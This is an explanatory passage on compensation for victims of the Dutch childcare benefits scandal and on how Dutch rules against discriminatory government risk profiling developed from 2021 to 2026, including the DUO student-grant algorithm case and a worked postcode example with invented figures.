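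Recognised victims can receive a flat sum of €30,000, but some have had to file objections to get it. In one case, a parent's objection arrived in June 2021. In May 2023, almost two years later, the committee that advises on such objections, Bezwaarschriftenadviescommissie hersteloperatie toeslagen (2023), recommended awarding the €30,000.

Parents whose losses were greater can claim further damages, and this part of the scheme has been the slowest. One route goes through a committee that calculates each parent's actual loss. By August 2024 it had produced only 540 decisions in four years, as Achahbar confirmed to Heite. Some 57,000 people had come forward as possible victims by November 2022, though not all of them would claim further damages. A foundation, Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, offered a faster route with standard amounts for different kinds of harm. It aimed, by May 2025, to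 bring 350 cases a week to the final conversation before a settlement, but in November 2024 it was not on course.

Heite asked whether a collective action could speed things up, with a court setting similar compensation for groups of similar cases. Achahbar preferred individual settlements if they could be completed within an acceptable time, and warned that major changes tend to cause delay at first, but was open to a collective settlement that parents could opt out of. The government aimed to finish paying actual damages in 2027. By mid-2026 it had spent more than €9 billion compensating victims, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported.

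## Rules for government risk profiling, 2021 to 2026

While investigating the Benefits Office, the Institute wrote general rules for officials who draw up risk profiles, which it published in December 2021 as *Discriminatie door risicoprofielen*. They apply to any authority that picks people for checks before it suspects them of anything, but not to the search for a known offender, in which a witness's description may include skin colour. The Institute drew the rules from court judgments and presented them as the legal minimum. In January 2025 it replaced them with a stricter version.

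### The test of 2021

An official first asks whether the profile treats people differently by race or nationality. It almost certainly treats people differently, since a profile exists to select some people and pass over others in a comparable position. It is harder to determine whether the difference is linked to race, which legally includes descent, or to nationality, which means only citizenship. For example, someone who came from Turkey as a child and now holds only a Dutch passport is of Turkish origin and Dutch nationality.

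The distinction may be direct or indirect. The Institute counts selection by a non-Western-sounding name as direct. To detect an indirect distinction, the official compares the people selected with everyone the profile could have selected. Neutral-looking criteria that can cause an indirect distinction include postcode, low literacy, a foreign number plate and the size of income-dependent benefits, according to the Institute. The Benefits Office had used benefit size in its "high benefit, high risk" rule.

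The official then asks whether the distinction is justified. The aim must be legitimate, and fighting fraud qualifies. The profile must be suitable, meaning that its criteria help achieve the aim. It must be necessary, so the authority has to show that no reasonable alternative exists. It must also be proportionate, with benefits that outweigh the harm. If race or nationality plays a part, the authority needs "very weighty reasons", and governments held to this standard nearly always lose at the European Court of Human Rights.

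An authority can never justify using race as the only or decisive factor in selecting people, or aiming a profile at a single origin or nationality. For checks on benefits, the General Equal Treatment Act also prohibits any direct use of race, even as one factor among many.

The Institute illustrated the test with two municipal cases. In 2004 Haarlem re-examined all 84 of its social assistance claimants born in Somalia. A court and the Institute's predecessor both found racial discrimination. Utrecht looked for undeclared property abroad among claimants born outside the Netherlands who had recently spent more than 28 days abroad. The criteria fitted 950 people. The city drew a random sample of 200 and investigated 169 of them. The Centrale Raad van Beroep, the highest court for social security cases, accepted this profile. It considered a foreign birthplace relevant to foreign property, and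 the profile did not single out one country.

The two cases left officials with a contradictory message. The Institute told them that descent could play no part in checks on benefits, but also gave them an example in which the highest court had allowed it. The Institute explained that the court had tested the Utrecht profile against the European Convention on Human Rights, which is less strict than the act.

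### Amnesty's case for a ban and the border-check ruling

In a 2021 letter, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, the interior minister concluded that the Institute's rules did not completely ban criteria related to descent, but that authorities could use them only in exceptional cases.

Abdul-Aliyeva and van Eijk, two policy officers at Amnesty International's Dutch section, thought this would still allow ethnic profiling. In *Discriminerende risicoprofielen* (2023), they asked readers to compare two people who score the same on every indicator except descent. Descent alone then decides who gets the higher score, however few points it carries, so a profile cannot discriminate "a little". They also rejected the idea that nationality is a safer criterion than race. An authority may need to know someone's citizenship to decide whether that person qualifies for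 a benefit, but when it treats foreign citizenship as a sign of likely fraud, it singles out a group as suspect because of their nationality.

They therefore asked for a statutory ban on using race, including nationality, in profiles meant to detect rule-breaking. The ban would not affect descriptions of suspects, and it might allow profiles that identify people who need help.

The comparison of two people proves that descent makes a difference in any profile that includes it, but not that the difference can never be justified. It also leaves the European Court's own formula, which rules out treatment based on ethnic origin "exclusively or to a decisive extent", with little meaning. The better argument for a ban is the practical one that authorities decide for themselves when an exception is justified, and the Benefits Office judged badly for years.

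An appeal court soon adopted much of the same reasoning. Amnesty, other organisations and two citizens had sued the state over border checks by the Koninklijke Marechaussee, the military police force that looks for people staying in the country illegally. In September 2021 the district court in The Hague allowed officers to use ethnicity as one factor among several. The appeal court reversed this on 14 February 2023. It held that ethnicity can be decisive even when other factors count, so officers may not use it in a selection profile. It left open a possible exception for helping potential victims, for instance of human trafficking.

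The ruling is final, but other courts had read the European formula more loosely. In *Risicoprofilering* (2024), a note to a parliamentary committee, the Institute said it was not yet clear whether the Supreme Court and the Centrale Raad van Beroep would follow the appeal court. It thought this would make little practical difference, because using race would almost never pass the strict justification test. The Institute recommended a ban on using descent as the norm. For doubtful cases, it wanted a binding review by an outside body, so that an authority could not grant itself an exception in a hurry.

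### What the Institute changed in 2025

In *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025), the Institute ruled out race as a factor in risk profiles in every field, including policing. It reasoned that an authority using a risk profile has no concrete information about the people it selects, only a supposed link between an ethnic group and rule-breaking, and that acting on that link stigmatises the whole group. Crime statistics cannot justify using race, partly because earlier selective checks may have distorted them. The Institute also ruled out profiling without any human involvement, which data protection law already prohibits.

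An authority can still use nationality in risk profiling only where citizenship itself matters to the rule it is enforcing, not merely because it raises the hit rate. The Institute's examples are international sanctions against a country and a tax offence that only people with several passports can commit. The citizenship indicator in the Benefits Office's risk classification model would fail this test, because foreign parents with a valid residence permit were entitled to childcare benefit.

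The Institute and Amnesty now want the same rule on race and differ on nationality only in a few rare cases. They still disagree about the rule's legal form. The Institute derives its ban from existing law, which a higher court could interpret differently, while Amnesty wants a statute that would settle the matter for Dutch authorities.

The new version is less strict on birthplace. In 2021 the Institute treated selection by foreign birthplace as a distinction by race, and cited Haarlem as an example of a direct distinction. The Institute now says that a single ethnic feature, such as country of birth, usually makes only an indirect distinction, unless the authority deliberately uses it as a racial marker. An authority can at least try to justify an indirect distinction.

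Most of the new material concerns prevention. The Institute concludes that authorities must not wait for a complaint, because they hold the data that could reveal a pattern. They must compare their criteria with known proxies before using a profile, regularly discuss warnings from staff and the public, and analyse the outcomes statistically when the warnings are serious.

The Institute's list of proxies is longer than in 2021. It includes family size, vocational education, a recently issued citizen service number and donations to a mosque. It also includes letter combinations in surnames, because investigators had found a Tax Administration selection rule that combined high care costs with surnames ending in "ic".

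The Institute warns separately about self-learning models, which can adopt criteria that nobody at the authority chose or evaluated, and it forbids the use of such criteria. Officials who cannot reconstruct why a model selected someone cannot justify the selection, and reviewers at the Benefits Office would have had this problem.

The February 2024 judgment in *Wa Baile v Switzerland* shows that governments may have to disprove discrimination if they neglect to prevent it. Wa Baile said that Swiss police had checked his identity because of his skin colour, while the officers said that he had behaved suspiciously. Reports had described ethnic profiling as a structural problem, yet the police lacked adequate training and procedures to prevent it. Partly for that reason, the European Court of Human Rights required Switzerland to prove that skin colour had played no role, and Switzerland could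 not.

### A worked example: postcode instead of nationality

Suppose a benefits agency removes nationality from its fraud model and adds points for certain postcodes. All the figures here are invented. The agency has 100,000 recipients, of whom 20,000 have a migration background, and can carry out 3,200 checks a year. It compares the postcode model with random checks and with checks on people whose reported childcare hours do not match the invoices.

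| Method | Selected, migration background | Selected, no migration background | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 3.2% (640) | 3.2% (2,560) | 160 |
| Postcode model | 8% (1,600) | 2% (1,600) | 256 |
| Mismatched invoices | 3.5% (700) | 3.1% (2,500) | 240 |

The postcode model contains neither race nor nationality, so it makes no direct distinction, but it does make an indirect one. Recipients with a migration background have an 8% chance of a check, compared with 2% for other recipients and 3.2% under random selection. The agency uses all recipients as its reference group. A comparison with the Dutch population would be misleading, because the share of people with a migration background may be different among recipients.

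The agency must justify the difference. Its aim of enforcing the benefit rules is legitimate, and the model is suitable because it finds 96 more violations than random checks. The Institute requires the agency to show this in a trial without penalties and to measure the effect of each criterion separately.

The model fails the necessity test. Matching invoices finds 16 fewer violations but selects the two groups at almost the same rate. Under the 2025 rules, an alternative that distinguishes less between groups counts as reasonable even if it is slightly less effective or slightly more expensive, so the agency is not allowed to use the postcodes.

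If the invoice method did not exist, the agency would have to weigh the 96 extra violations against 960 extra checks on people with a migration background. It would also have to consider the seriousness of the violations, the risk of stigma, and how intrusive the checks are, since an unannounced home visit weighs more heavily than a quick look at a register. The Institute expects profiles with a substantial effect on ethnic groups to pass this last test only with great difficulty.

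The example also shows why a single statistical measure of fairness is not enough to judge a risk profile. Suppose that in both groups, 8% of the people selected by postcode had broken the rules. The model would treat the groups equally in the sense that a check is equally likely to find a violation in either, but it would still select one group four times as often. The Institute's test uses the selection rates to establish whether there is a distinction, and the number of violations found to help decide whether the profile is suitable. The agency cannot determine from either figure whether the harm is justified.

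The agency cannot tell from targeted checks how many violations it missed among people it never selected, so it needs random checks to estimate that number. It also needs data on people's origins, which are sensitive personal data. The Institute acknowledges that lawyers disagree about whether European data protection law gives agencies a sufficient basis for using such data.

### DUO, a model without nationality

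DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs), the agency that pays student grants, used a real model of this kind from 2012 to 2023. Students who live away from their parents receive about €200 a month more, according to DutchNews.nl (2024), and the algorithm was used to look for students who claimed the larger grant while living at home. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) explains that a vocational course, a lower age and a shorter distance to the parents' address each raised the risk score. Staff then used further criteria to decide whom to visit. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, the designers had relied on their own experience and common sense, and DUO never evaluated the system.

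In June 2023, 32 lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had represented against DUO had a migration background. The figure is weak evidence of how DUO selected students overall, because it covers only those who had found a lawyer. It was still alarming enough that the education minister stopped the algorithm, switched to random selection and ordered an outside investigation.

The accountancy firm PwC concluded in March 2024 that DUO's fraud detection system had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background, and the government apologised. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* quotes the finding that by 2010 employees were mainly choosing vocational students with "a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for home visits. Nobody had adapted the risk profile in response to this warning sign.

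The first investigators had no hard data on students' origins and relied on surnames and estimates. Algorithm Audit, a foundation that advises on algorithms, then obtained figures from Statistics Netherlands. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), the education minister told parliament that the new results suggested an even stronger bias. All three criteria in the algorithm correlated with a non-European migration background.

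Leaving nationality out could not prevent this. Students in vocational education are more likely to have a migration background, so extra points for a vocational course go more often to students with that background, even if the model contains no data on origin. The omission also made the effect harder to see, because DUO had no figures for comparing the groups. The Institute also cites Algorithm Audit's finding that several of the risk factors were ineffective, which would be enough to fail the suitability test.

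In October 2024 a district court annulled a decision to withdraw a student's grant, because a discriminatory risk profile had led to the investigation. The Institute had been more lenient in its first rulings on the Benefits Office, since it accepted the selection itself. In November 2024 the education minister announced that DUO would reverse all decisions based on the system and repay the students.

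Amnesty also accuses DUO of discriminating by social and economic position, because the model treated vocational students as less trustworthy. The Institute's rules cover only race and nationality, not that complaint.

### Guidance or a halt

Dutch authorities can choose whether to work through the Institute's test, but they must obey the ban on discrimination either way. In a second *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the interior minister called the new rules important guidance and promised to encourage agencies and municipalities to use them, but did not require it. The minister argued that profiling can direct scarce staff to where they are most useful, spare other people unnecessary checks, and help prevent or correct mistakes. The minister also cited an evaluation of earlier training, which found that municipalities wanted practical guidance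 that fit their existing programmes.

This approach depends on goodwill, because the Institute talks mainly to organisations that come forward themselves. The minister described these organisations as motivated and willing. An agency that ignores warnings for years, as DUO did, is unlikely to be among them. However, the minister promised to approach municipalities together with the Institute.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk, including an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights. The Institute expects most risk profiles to fall into this class. Amnesty is less sure, because a simple scoring rule like DUO's may not count as an AI system. Amnesty wants Dutch law to ban risk profiling by default, with exceptions only for authorities that can guarantee equal treatment and sufficient safeguards.

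Cursor's *State Commission*, an article on a university news site, reports that the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism went further in 2026 and wants authorities to stop using data-driven profiling in public tasks and services altogether. The commission argued that filtering people by postcode, education, income or other characteristics can easily lead to unlawful discrimination, and it referred explicitly to DUO. The government had set up the commission in 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal, and had also asked it to examine a ban on using descent as a risk indicator.

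With a halt, authorities would no longer have to find every proxy, and random checks would give them more reliable figures on how common violations are. But in the invented example, the agency would miss 80 violations a year if it gave up the invoice method, even though that method hardly distinguishes between the groups. A halt to data-driven profiling would also not by itself stop officials from acting on their own suspicions. DUO employees were picking out students by surname before the algorithm came into use, and Benefits Office staff listed Ghanaian and Bulgarian applicants by hand.
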